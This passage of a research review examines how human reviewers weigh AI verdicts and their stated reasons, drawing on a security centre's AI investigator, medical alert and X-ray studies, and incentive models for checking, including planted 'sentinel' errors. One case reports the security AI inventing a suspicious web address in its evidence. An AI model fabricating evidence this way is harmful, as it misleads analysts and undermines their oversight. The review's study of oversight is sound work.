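The university's AI system investigated alerts by searching logs and outside databases, then drafted a report with evidence, a verdict and a recommended action. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 real cases between late April and the end of July 2026. Most of them were presumably students, as most of the centre's staff are. They kept at least some of the draft's text in 91% of cases, but agreed with its verdict in only 67% and kept its recommendation in 69%.

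These figures suggest that analysts treated the evidence and the verdict separately, though the gap between 91% and 67% exaggerates how much they disagreed with the AI. The AI called 40 alerts "uncertain", and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 concerned the same tunnelling service, which can look suspicious but is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. Keeping the text also saved analysts from writing a report, so they had a reason to keep it even if it had not influenced them.

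Analysts and the AI reached opposite verdicts in only seven cases, and in all seven the AI labeled the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. One was a clear error by the AI. In five others, they disagreed about how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a known attack pattern. The analysts had the same facts as the AI but weighed them differently, which is hard to explain if people follow the verdict and skip the reasons.

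The counts imply that the analysts agreed with all 38 of the AI's benign verdicts. In security work, closing a real attack as benign is a more dangerous mistake than treating harmless activity as an attack. Nobody independently rechecked these cases, so the AI may have been right about all 38, or the analysts may have been less careful when its verdict let them close a case quickly.

The strongest hint about checking came from a change in how the system presented its evidence. At first it reported its database search results as text. The results were correct, but analysts would not rely on them, and one insisted on repeating every search. In late May the researchers added screenshots of the original pages. The share of the centre's cases that went through the system rose from about 1% in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four.

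A screenshot lets an analyst confirm a search result without repeating the search. It was also harder to fake, because the language model could write text but not produce images. This fits the argument that reasons help when they are quick to check. But analysts had handled only three cases with the system before the change, too few for a useful comparison with the later ones. Analysts also gained practice, and the researchers revised the report layout in July. The centre's own reports normally include screenshots, so analysts may have wanted them for the file as much as for checking.

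In one case the system listed a suspicious web address that it had made up, and the analyst caught the error by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues cite this as a sign of vigilance, but we can't tell from one caught fabrication how many others went unnoticed.

### Which laboratory findings the records support

The records count against the strict claim that reviewers accept verdicts whatever comes with them. The same people at Anoki accepted most product findings but rejected four-fifths of the pronunciation flags. However, they may have learned that pronunciation flags were unreliable and stopped reading them closely. They would then be responding to the category of flag, a habit that can develop over hundreds of cases and that a short experiment would miss.

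Support for the checking view is broader. Reviewers accepted more findings of a kind they could check at a glance, security analysts used a system more after it showed its sources, and analysts at eSentire asked for help understanding the evidence. Precision could also explain the first result, practice the second, and restricted access the third. Because these explanations differ, it would be something of a coincidence if none of the results had anything to do with checking. However, none of the records shows that checkable reasons helped reviewers tell correct alerts or recommendations from incorrect ones.

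Doctors' override reasons and the disputes over internet addresses support one part of the view that reviewers overrule systems whose reasons they find inadequate. They show that people at work sometimes accept a reason as true and still reject the verdict. The records can't show whether those people would have overridden fewer verdicts if the reason had been hidden.

The jump from 19% to 57% at Anoki could have happened because convincing findings persuaded the reviewer to mark sound scenes as defective, or because the findings revealed real defects. The MIT Solve experiment is better evidence of persuasion because it randomly varied whether screeners saw a rationale with the verdict.

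The drug alerts also show a limit to how far laboratory results apply. Many experiments test whether reasons make people more critical when they start out accepting most verdicts, but the doctors in Riyadh accepted about 5%. For them, a better reason would have to make a few important alerts stand out from thousands that they had good grounds to override, and an experiment with 20 cases can't reproduce those conditions.

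### A trial that would isolate the reason

None of these work records comes from a trial that randomly varied the stated reason and kept the rest of the flag the same. An organisation with a large queue could run one. For each flag, the software would randomly show either the verdict alone or the verdict with its usual reason. The score, colour, severity level and number of clicks needed to accept or override would stay the same. A third group of flags could show a reason of similar length that adds no information.

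A panel would then judge a random sample of the cases without seeing the flag or the reviewer's decision. Unlike the samples in the drug-alert reviews, this one would have to include acceptances as well as overrides so that the researchers could calculate discrimination for each version.

The size of the trial depends on how many wrong verdicts it needs. Suppose reviewers accept 50% of wrong verdicts when no reason is shown, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 40% when one is. They need about 390 wrong verdicts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the 5% significance level, which are the usual standards. If one flag in five is wrong, that means about 1,950 flags per group, and more if some reviewers accept verdicts much more readily than others. A busy moderation team could review that many in days. The panel's judgements would take longer and probably cost more.

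Randomising individual flags can understate the effect of showing reasons, because a reviewer who reads reasons on half her flags may learn from them how the system goes wrong and use that knowledge on the other half. The organisation could avoid this by assigning whole teams to one version for several weeks, but it would need many more reviewers. Running the trial for months would also show whether reviewers stop reading the reasons as they get used to them.

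Hospitals would have to be more careful, since hiding the reason for a serious alert could harm a patient. They could keep the current wording as the minimum and randomly add detail to some alerts, such as the date and result of the patient's last kidney test. A separate trial could move borderline alerts between severity levels without changing their text. Together, the trials would show whether doctors respond to the explanation or to the interruption.

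## Whether expertise changes how reasons are weighed

A reason that convinces a trainee may not convince a specialist. Suppose a system flags a payment as fraud because someone used the same card in another country an hour earlier. A new analyst may take this as proof that the card was stolen. A more experienced analyst sees that the earlier payment was online, so the card did not have to be in both countries, and approves the payment.

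Researchers use "expertise" to mean several things, including knowledge of the subject, experience with the particular system, and seniority. A pharmacist in her first week at a hospital knows which drugs interact but not which of the hospital's alerts are usually false. A technician who has handled those alerts for five years may know this without knowing much pharmacology. The head of the pharmacy outranks them both but may rarely see an alert.

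Knowledge of the subject helps a reviewer judge whether a reason is true and relevant. Experience with the system helps her estimate how often flags with that reason are right. Seniority gives her no information about the case, though it may make her more willing to overrule the system.

Subject experts may use their knowledge to test the reasons given for a verdict. If so, a bad reason should deter them from accepting a wrong verdict more than it deters novices. Or they may trust their own judgement and skip the reasons, in which case changing the reasons should affect only the novices. Either way, experts would probably catch more wrong verdicts because they understand the cases better. To show that expertise changes how people weigh reasons, a researcher therefore has to compare how much the reasons change each group's decisions.

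### An emergency department's medication alerts

*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) examined 102,887 alerts from a Seoul hospital's emergency department between July 2016 and December 2017. The software checked each drug order as the doctor entered it and showed any warning as a line of text in the order form. About two-thirds of the warnings concerned the dose.

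The table compares residents (doctors in specialist training), fellows (doctors who have finished that training and are specialising further) and faculty (the most senior group). The numbers of alerts per doctor are calculated from the other columns.

| Rank | Doctors | Alerts | Alerts per doctor | Overridden | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 357 | 93,022 | 261 | 64.15% | 1 (reference) |
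| Fellows | 154 | 8,174 | 53 | 61.08% | 0.90 |
| Faculty | 100 | 1,691 | 17 | 55.88% | 0.73 |

The adjusted odds ratio compares the odds that faculty and residents override an alert, after allowing for the doctor's specialty, the patient's severity and main complaint, and the type of alert and drug. A ratio of 0.73 means that if residents override 64% of alerts, faculty would override about 57% of similar ones.

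Yoo and colleagues note that people generally expect the opposite, because experienced doctors "already know" what the alert tells them. They conclude that even experienced physicians need the system's help. But the gap doesn't show that faculty read the reasons more carefully or needed them.

The software recorded what doctors ordered but not whether they had read the warnings. Yoo and colleagues counted an override when a doctor completed an order without changing what the alert had warned about. Since the warnings did not interrupt the doctor, some of these overrides may have come from residents who never noticed the text.

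Faculty may also have received better alerts, which the adjustment could miss because it counts a dose slightly above the limit and a dose three times the limit as the same type of alert. Nobody judged whether the alerts should have been followed, so the extra alerts that faculty followed may have been useful or pointless. The patient's complaint made a much bigger difference than rank did. Doctors overrode 86% of alerts for patients with cuts but only 49% for patients with nausea or vomiting.

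In this department, each resident also saw about 15 times as many of these alerts as a faculty member did. The residents may have stopped reading the warnings or learned which ones were usually wrong. In either case, their greater experience with the system would explain the gap better than rank would.

The statistical model has no term for the individual doctor, so a few faculty members who handled many of the 1,691 alerts and rarely overrode them could account for much of the difference.

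### Reasons that match a wrong verdict

In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) varied the reasons themselves and measured expertise with a test. They recruited 136 people, mostly through birding and conservation groups and a filtered online panel, and asked them to identify six birds. They used the scores to classify 83 participants as experts (average score 84%) and 53 as non-experts (average score 39%).

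Each participant then identified 12 more birds. They answered alone, saw an AI's identification with an explanation, and answered again. Some participants saw three photographs of similar birds as the explanation, and others saw a sentence describing features such as a grey head or a white belly. The AI was right about six of the birds.

Half of the explanations matched the species the AI had named. Spitzer and colleagues call these "correct" and the others "incorrect", even when the AI had named the wrong bird, so "matching" and "mismatched" are clearer terms. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, and its answer came with three photographs of Tennessee warblers. This explanation counted as incorrect, while three photographs of orange-crowned warblers would have counted as correct.

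When experts had identified a bird correctly and the AI then named the wrong one, they kept their answer 57% of the time if the photographs given as reasons were mismatched, but only 29% of the time if they were three consistent pictures of the wrong species (p < 0.001). The photographs therefore strongly influenced the experts, but helped them only when they revealed the error.

Besides exposing a bad reason, mismatched photographs could also support an expert's own correct answer. In about 60% of the cases where the AI was wrong and the photographs didn't match its verdict, they were consistent with the bird on the screen. An expert who had recognised a Tennessee warbler might see three more of them and become more confident in her answer.

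The written explanations had no comparable effect. Experts kept their right answers only 9 percentage points more often when the text matched the AI's wrong verdict, possibly because a sentence about a yellow bird with a small beak fits many species and gives an expert little to test. In *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues report that 69 people in the experiment read text explanations. Some explanations said that the bird was "definitely" a certain species and others that it "might be", but the tone made no detectable difference to how people used the advice.

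Non-experts responded to the photographs too. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer 26 percentage points more often if the photographs matched it than if they didn't. With text, the difference was only 3 points.

The experiment provides very little evidence about whether non-experts can resist a wrong verdict, because they rarely started with a right answer. Their scores imply that they identified only 6% to 8% of the birds unaided. At that rate, the 53 non-experts together would have started with only about two dozen right answers on the birds that the AI got wrong. Even the experts identified fewer than half of the birds unaided, so the 57% and 29% figures are probably each based on about 60 decisions or fewer.

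No group saw the species name without an explanation, so we can't tell whether matching photographs made wrong verdicts more convincing or mismatched photographs made them less convincing.

With the AI's help, experts were right about 55% to 57% of the time, more often than either they or the AI were right alone. Non-experts with the AI's help were right 43% to 46% of the time. The AI alone was right half the time, so non-experts would have done better to accept all its verdicts.

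### Radiologists and other doctors

Radiologists train specifically to read medical images, while emergency and internal medicine doctors often read chest X-rays with much less training. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 of these other doctors. Each diagnosed eight patients with the help of written findings and a suggested diagnosis, which were wrong for two patients.

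| Response to the two pieces of wrong advice | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis both times | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Wrong diagnosis both times | 27.5% | 41.7% |

Expertise clearly helped, but it gave limited protection against wrong advice. Accuracy was 40 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice for radiologists, and 38 points lower for the other doctors. Some of the errors would have happened anyway, but we can't tell how many because everyone in the experiment received advice.

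The radiologists' scepticism showed more clearly in their ratings of the advice than in their diagnoses. They often seemed to sense when advice was wrong, rating it one point lower than right advice on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.4 points lower for the other doctors. They also rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a radiologist, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses.

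Unlike that experiment, a later one by Gaube and colleagues varied the reasons. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) describes this study of 106 radiologists and 117 other doctors. This time all the advice was correct, and in half of the cases arrows pointed to the part of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. Accuracy was higher with the arrows, by 5.7 points among the other doctors (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.12).

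As the title suggests, the researchers conclude that the non-radiologists benefited. That is reasonable, but it doesn't mean they benefited more than the radiologists. The two groups' gains differed by only about two points, and the main statistical model did not test that difference. Radiologists also had less room to improve, since they were already right about nine times in ten. The arrows also seemed to help radiologists considerably on the hardest case.

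A bigger problem is that this gain in accuracy was only a gain in agreement with the advice. Because the advice was always right, the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the doctor agreed with the advice. The arrows could have raised agreement either by helping doctors check the suggested diagnosis or by making it look more authoritative.

Specialty predicted accuracy in this experiment, but years of experience did not. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.2 times as high for radiologists as for the other participants. Each extra year in practice multiplied the odds by 0.99, which was not a detectable effect. In the 2021 experiment, however, radiologists with more years of experience were more accurate. Years of experience are a rougher measure of what someone knows than a direct test.

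Other work shows that explanations can help specialists substantially. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, which averages their accuracy on X-rays with and without lesions, was 79.1% when they saw only the AI's verdict and 83.8% when they also saw an explanation. The 95% interval for the difference was 1.1 to 8.3 points, and the result held after adjusting for the radiologists' length of service.

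Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the improvement must have come from the healthy ones. The figures imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of healthy X-rays without explanations and 77% with them. Perhaps the explanations showed them that the AI had reacted to something harmless.

But the kind of explanation may also lead specialists to trust wrong advice more. In *Care to Explain*, Prinster, Mahmood and Saria (2024) compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. One drew a box around the suspicious area, and the other showed example X-rays (RSNA's *AI influences diagnostic decisions* illustrates both). On a measure the researchers call simple trust, both radiologists and other doctors trusted the advice more with the box, whether or not the advice was correct.

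### Which reasons experts choose to read

These experiments showed everyone the explanation, but Arnold, Herbert and colleagues (2006), in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, let users choose whether to open it. They studied a knowledge-based system, an older kind of software that applies rules and facts drawn from human specialists. It offered feedforward explanations, which come before the recommendation, and feedback explanations, which come after it.

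Novices opened more feedforward explanations, and experts opened more feedback explanations. Novices also preferred declarative explanations, which give facts and concepts, while experts preferred procedural ones, which describe how to get from the facts to a conclusion. It looks as though novices wanted to learn how to approach the problem, while experts wanted to compare the system's reasoning with their own.

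Arnold and colleagues found that the more feedback explanations experts used, the more closely they followed the recommendation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts have no interest in reasons. But participants chose what to read, so the experts who read most may already have been inclined to agree.

Nah and Benbasat (2004), in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*, found that experts working in groups were more critical than novices and harder for a knowledge-based system to persuade. An expert may start out more sceptical but still change her mind when an explanation answers her objection, while a novice may have accepted the recommendation before reading any explanation.

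### What clinicians believe about juniors

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care. They concluded that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. One senior nurse said of junior staff that "they're the ones who need the explanations more so than the senior people". The researchers also concluded that explanations become less important as clinicians get used to a tool and see that it works.

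The interviews provide little evidence for either claim. Only two of the 14 participants said experience affects the need for explanations, while six mentioned the complexity of the patient's condition or the decision. Only three had less than ten years' experience, so the interviews contain more about juniors from senior staff than from juniors themselves. None of the 14 had used an AI-driven decision tool at work, so they could only predict how familiarity would change their behaviour.

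Participants also looked at two examples in which a system had correctly predicted that a patient would deteriorate, but two methods of explaining the prediction gave different reasons. For one patient, the first method's main factor was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, which the second method did not list. Participants were not very concerned about the disagreement as long as the prediction was accurate. But a nurse at the bedside doesn't yet know whether the prediction is accurate, and the reason is part of what she uses to judge it.

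Some of the measured behaviour fits the belief that junior staff need explanations more often. Doctors without specialist training benefited from arrows on X-rays. But experts also changed their minds when they saw photographs of birds, and radiologists improved when the AI explained its conclusions. Senior staff may need explanations less often but still be strongly influenced by the ones they see.

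Twelve of the 14 participants said they trusted a system more when it agreed with their own thinking. This could lead experienced staff to examine a reason closely when it conflicts with their judgement but accept it with little scrutiny when it agrees. If the expert and the system have made the same mistake, a reason that feels familiar will make the mistake harder to notice.

### Studies that found no difference

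*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 34 of which examined expertise. Ten measured the effect of expertise on whether clinicians followed AI advice. Five found that experts followed it less than non-experts, and five found no clear relationship. In a larger group of studies that measured performance, nine found that AI advice helped experts and non-experts about equally, six that it helped non-experts more, and two that it helped experts more.

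Most of these comparisons concern advice as a whole, not the reasons for it. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, for example, ten lung-cancer specialists and ten other doctors all received a model's predictions together with explanations. Both groups became better at predicting whether treatment would control a patient's disease, but the explanations may not have helped.

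The studies in the review also defined expertise differently, some by years of experience and others by level of training. If knowledge of the subject affects how reviewers weigh reasons but years of experience don't, combining these studies will give mixed results.

Two experiments described earlier found no effect of expertise. Experience did not predict how much AI advice influenced the intensive-care doctors, and the rationales in the MIT Solve experiment swayed experts and lay screeners alike. These results are evidence against the idea that experience generally protects people from influence, but weaker evidence against the idea that knowledge helps people detect bad reasons, because neither task gave experts much chance to do so. The intensive-care doctors were choosing doses with no agreed right answer, and all of them were specialists, so the experiment compared more experienced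 specialists with less experienced ones. At MIT Solve, the rationales had the most influence on matters of opinion.

Differences between experts and novices are also hard to detect. A study with equal numbers of each needs about four times as many participants to detect a difference in how the two groups respond to a reason as it does to detect an average response of the same size across all participants. A study just large enough to show that explanations matter will therefore usually be too small to show whether they matter more to novices.

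### When expertise helps

Expertise is most useful when a reason contains a claim that the reviewer knows to be false. Suppose a system flags a post because it contains "a known extremist slogan". A moderator who follows the local football league recognises the phrase as a supporters' chant and overrides the flag. A colleague with ten more years in moderation but no interest in football may remove the post. Job title and length of service do not show who has such specific knowledge.

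The football fan loses her advantage if the stated reason is only "likely extremist content", because she has to notice the chant without help. Her knowledge also helps less if the phrase really is an extremist slogan but the author is quoting it in a news report. Like the birders who saw three consistent photographs of the wrong species, she may find the evidence convincing because she recognises it. Even Snapchat's professional moderators did not catch significantly more wrong flags when words were tagged for them.

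Experience with the system should help reviewers weigh its reasons when they find out which flags were right. An analyst who learns a week later that a flagged payment was legitimate can gradually learn which stated reasons to distrust. A doctor who overrides hundreds of dose warnings without hearing what happened to the patients learns mainly which warnings are a nuisance. None of the studies described here varied experience with the system separately from knowledge of the subject, so the effect of that experience on how people weigh reasons remains largely untested.

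There is no good evidence that seniority helps by itself. If an organisation sends difficult flags to its most senior staff, they may go to people who rarely see such cases. It could instead give reviewers a short test, as Spitzer and colleagues did in their study using birds. The test would use past flags with known outcomes and include some wrong verdicts with plausible reasons. The results would show which reviewers can recognise a bad reason in each kind of case, and the organisation could assign flags accordingly.

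## How pay, workload and blame change how reasons are weighed

A reviewer who could recognise a bad reason may not look at it closely, because checking takes time and someone else may suffer the consequences of a mistake. The maze experiments described earlier rest on the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. A short formula shows when checking is worth the effort.

### When checking pays

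Let p be the probability that a verdict is wrong, q the probability that a check reveals the error, c the cost of the check, and L the cost to the reviewer of missing an error. If she accepts the verdict unchecked, she loses pL on average. If she checks first, she pays c and still loses p(1 − q)L, because some errors get past the check. Checking pays when:

p × q × L > c

Suppose a fraud analyst spends $0.50 worth of time on a check that reveals 80% of errors. If the system is wrong about one payment in five, checking is worth her time if a missed error costs her more than $3.13. If the system is wrong about one in a hundred, that threshold rises to $62.50.

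A checkable reason lowers c, the cost of checking. If the reason links to the account log entry showing a changed delivery address, the check might cost only $0.10. A reason that is merely persuasive leaves the cost at $0.50 but lowers the analyst's estimate of p.

| What the analyst sees | True error rate | Her estimate | Cost of a check | Checking seems worthwhile if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
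| Verdict alone | 20% | 20% | $0.50 | $3.13 |
| Verdict alone | 1% | 1% | $0.50 | $62.50 |
| Checkable reason | 20% | 20% | $0.10 | $0.63 |
| Checkable reason | 1% | 1% | $0.10 | $12.50 |
| Persuasive reason | 20% | 5% | $0.50 | $12.50 |

The persuaded analyst is mistaken because the system is still wrong 20% of the time. If the reason did accompany correct verdicts more often, she would be right to lower her estimate of the error rate and check less. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge an AI's capability in this way. In the model, their misjudgements help determine whether a better AI improves joint performance.

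The formula leaves out the chance that a check misleads the analyst into overriding a correct verdict, which would make checking less worthwhile. It also counts only the harm a missed error does to her. A fraud that costs the retailer $300 may do her no harm, and then even a very quick check isn't worth her time.

### Workload

When the workload is heavy, time spent checking one flag leaves less for the others. Suppose an analyst has seven hours to review 300 payments and needs a minute to decide on each one, even without checking it. That leaves two hours, enough for 60 two-minute checks. A reason that cut each check to 30 seconds would let her make 240. With 420 payments, she would have no time left for checks, so a reason that was easier to check would make no difference.

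Suppose a reviewer has two hours for 300 payments. Reading the reason for each takes ten seconds, which leaves her 70 minutes for checks. If the reasons shorten a check from two minutes to 30 seconds, they are worth reading, because she can make 140 checks instead of 60. If a check still takes two minutes, she can make only 35, and she gains only if the reasons show her which payments to check.

### Why better systems make oversight more expensive

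An employer can give reviewers a stronger incentive to check the AI's output by paying them for correct decisions. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox (Wharton, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). Their argument assumes that checking takes effort and that the AI's errors are rare and hard to predict, so reviewers have to examine output that is almost always right.

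In the fraud example, an analyst paid a fixed amount for each correct decision loses that amount by missing an error. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, the payment has to be at least $62.50 to make checking worthwhile for the analyst. Since 998 of every 1,000 final decisions would be correct, the employer would pay about $62,400 for $500 worth of checking that catches eight errors. If the system were wrong 20% of the time, the employer would pay about $3,000 per 1,000 flags and catch 160 errors.

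Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational firm may delay adopting a better AI, let the AI work without oversight, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people attentive. Oversight costs less when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. A stated reason could help if it showed which few flags were doubtful, because the AI might be wrong often enough on those flags to justify checking them, even if it was rarely wrong overall.

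Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version of the argument in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, a worker sees the AI's answer and chooses how much effort to put into checking it. More effort catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort helps less and is more burdensome. The employer can't observe effort, so pay depends only on which answers turn out to be correct. The worker is rational, knows the AI's error rate and never receives negative pay.

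If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers and the worker cares only about average earnings, then keeping effort above any fixed level requires:

expected pay ≥ C / p

Here C is a constant that depends on the level of effort. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the minimum. With more elaborate schemes, such as random spot checks or a bonus for high overall accuracy, the minimum may rise more slowly, in proportion to log(1/p), but it still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

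The assumption that pay can't be negative matters a lot. If the employer could fine the analyst $62.50 for each missed error, she would have the same incentive to check as with the reward. She would miss two errors per 1,000 flags and lose $125, which the employer could cheaply compensate her for. The threat of dismissal or a damaged reputation can work like a fine, so an organisation that couldn't afford to reward careful checking may still get it through blame.

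### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose a different remedy. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small random share of tasks, called sentinel tasks, and pays a bonus for each one the worker corrects. The worker doesn't know which tasks these are, so she has a reason to check all of them. Her best level of effort satisfies:

ρ × u(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

In this formula, ρ is the share of sentinel tasks and u(b) is the value the reviewer places on the bonus. q′(e) is the extra chance of catching an error from slightly more effort, and c′(e) is the burden of that extra effort. The AI's error rate does not appear, so the bonus doesn't have to grow as the AI improves.

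In the fraud example, suppose the retailer plants errors in 5% of flags. A bonus of just over $12.50 for each one an analyst corrects then makes checking worthwhile, even if the system never makes a mistake of its own. An analyst who checks every flag corrects 40 of the 50 planted errors in 1,000 flags and earns about $500 in bonuses, whereas rewarding every correct decision would cost $62,400.

Bonuses tied to sentinel tasks work only if the employer knows the right answer to each one and reviewers can't tell them from ordinary tasks. Yin and colleagues suggest creating them by altering the AI's output or reusing past errors that people have already corrected. Sentinel tasks are harder to disguise when the output includes reasons, because each planted error also needs a reason as convincing as the system's usual ones. If the planted reasons are clumsy, reviewers can learn to spot them and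 collect the bonus without getting better at catching real errors. Reusing past errors with their original reasons would avoid this, but a very accurate system makes few errors to reuse.

Planted errors also have to be harmless. A hospital could not show a pharmacist a false approval unless something else would stop the drug from reaching the patient.

### A bonus for working without the AI

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested another way to pay for effort. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem alone. A rational person accepts when:

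AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance − cost of effort / (reward + penalty)

Suppose a person earns 6 pence for a right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and values the effort of working out the answer at 1 penny. Avoiding that effort is then worth about 17 percentage points of accuracy, so someone who would be right 80% of the time alone should accept the answer of an AI that is right only 64% of the time. The employer would see this as over-reliance, but the person is slightly better off once effort is counted.

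Holstein and colleagues gave 180 American participants five minutes each to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and confidence level, then either followed the AI or went to another screen to choose from 16 possible answers themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to each of three payment schemes, all with the same maximum of £1.80.

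| | Flat reward | Bonus on every image | Bonus where AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per right answer | 6p | 3p, plus 3p if solved alone | 3p, plus 6p if solved alone on an eligible image |
| Followed the AI, all images | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Followed it where people usually do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Followed it where the AI usually does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
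| Accuracy where the AI usually does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people less likely to follow the AI on images where people usually do better, so over-reliance fell. People also followed it less on images where the AI does better, which Holstein and colleagues call under-reliance. But accuracy on those images rose, so people can't have been overriding more of the AI's right answers. Many chose to solve an image themselves and then entered the answer the AI had just given them, apparently to collect the bonus. The rate was 45% with the bonus on every image, 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% with no bonus.

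The effect on overall accuracy is much less certain than the paper suggests. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, well below the 2 or so needed for significance. The paper reports 5.04, apparently because its method of weighting participants makes the data look far more precise than they are. By the same calculation, the gain on images where people do better could also be chance. The drop in how often people followed the AI was more than ten times as large and is not in doubt.

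People with the targeted bonus also found the task more mentally demanding and completed fewer images. In five minutes they gave roughly 15 right answers each, compared with 16 for people on the flat reward, so an organisation with a long queue might prefer the flat reward.

Holstein and colleagues didn't show participants any stated reasons, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the bonuses would have led people to read them. The bonus could even discourage reading them, because someone who is paid extra for solving an image on their own earns nothing extra by checking the AI's reasons and then following its answer.

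### How effort changes with the system's confidence

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) kept pay the same and varied the AI's confidence. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The screen showed GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true, with a link to a Google search. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct judgement, and accuracy also improved their chances of winning $20 in a lottery.

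Excluding the lottery, a check that revealed 80% of errors was worth 14 cents when the AI was 50% sure and 1.4 cents when it was 95% sure. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent an average of 47 seconds per statement, and about 40% less time when the AI was certain that a statement was true than when it was 50% sure.

Participants didn't follow the AI closely enough when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, where they would have been right more often if they had always gone along with it. They did better than the AI when it was unsure, and were right 62% of the time when its probability was 50%. Across all statements, they were right 73.5% of the time, while someone who always followed the AI would have been right 73.3% of the time.

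Agarwal and colleagues attribute the excessive overrides mostly to overconfidence. Participants gave the AI's probability about the right weight but trusted their own information too much. 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. The drop in effort did much less harm because it only slightly reduced the quality of the information they gathered.

The researchers calculated that the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and leave the rest to people, which would raise accuracy to 75.1%. A second experiment in September 2024 tested this and four other policies, and the results came within 1.6 points of the predictions. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements improved accuracy by almost nothing.

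GPT-4o is now an old model, so the 2026 version also estimates the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming that people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The best policy would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though much less than with GPT-4o, and would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

Participants saw no stated reasons, so the experiment does not show how reasons would affect their effort or overconfidence. A reason that makes a verdict seem more certain might reduce effort in the same way, but it could also correct the overconfidence by showing people a fact they had missed.

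### Being accountable for the decision

Accountability, or having to answer to someone for a decision, makes a mistake worse for the person who makes it, even if their pay doesn't change. Research on accountability and automation goes back to studies of flying in the 1990s. In *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, students on simulated flights had a computer aid that gave correct instructions 94% of the time. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. On the six occasions when the two conflicted, the students followed the aid an average of 3.92 times. Checking the gauges took little effort, but they were also steering and watching a map.

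In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit among 52 undergraduates in a simulated combat task. Participants whose aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among participants who were accountable.

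*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, though pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported the same pattern among students and pilots, but some of the pilots may have been in both studies.

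Perhaps the pilots already felt responsible for the aircraft, so a researcher's instructions added little. The link between feeling accountable and checking may also exist because conscientious pilots tend to do both. Either way, an organisation can't assume that telling reviewers they are accountable will make them check more.

### Who pays for the harm

Liability law can also change what a mistake costs. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models the choice between holding an AI's developer liable and holding its operator liable. In the model, the operator, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may harm someone else, and can buy an AI's recommendation first. The AI sometimes hallucinates, which makes its recommendation no better than a coin toss. The operator can pay for a check that catches some hallucinations and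 never raises a false alarm.

De Chiara and colleagues assume in their model that everyone is risk-neutral, that the operator can't see how much the developer has invested in accuracy, and that harm damages the operator's reputation whoever pays the compensation. Operators who are liable have the right incentives to check the AI and to choose between the options, but the developer then has no reason to invest in accuracy. If the developer is liable instead, it invests in accuracy, but operators check too little. The researchers conclude that operator liability is better only when checking is critical, and that the case for developer liability strengthens as the technology improves.

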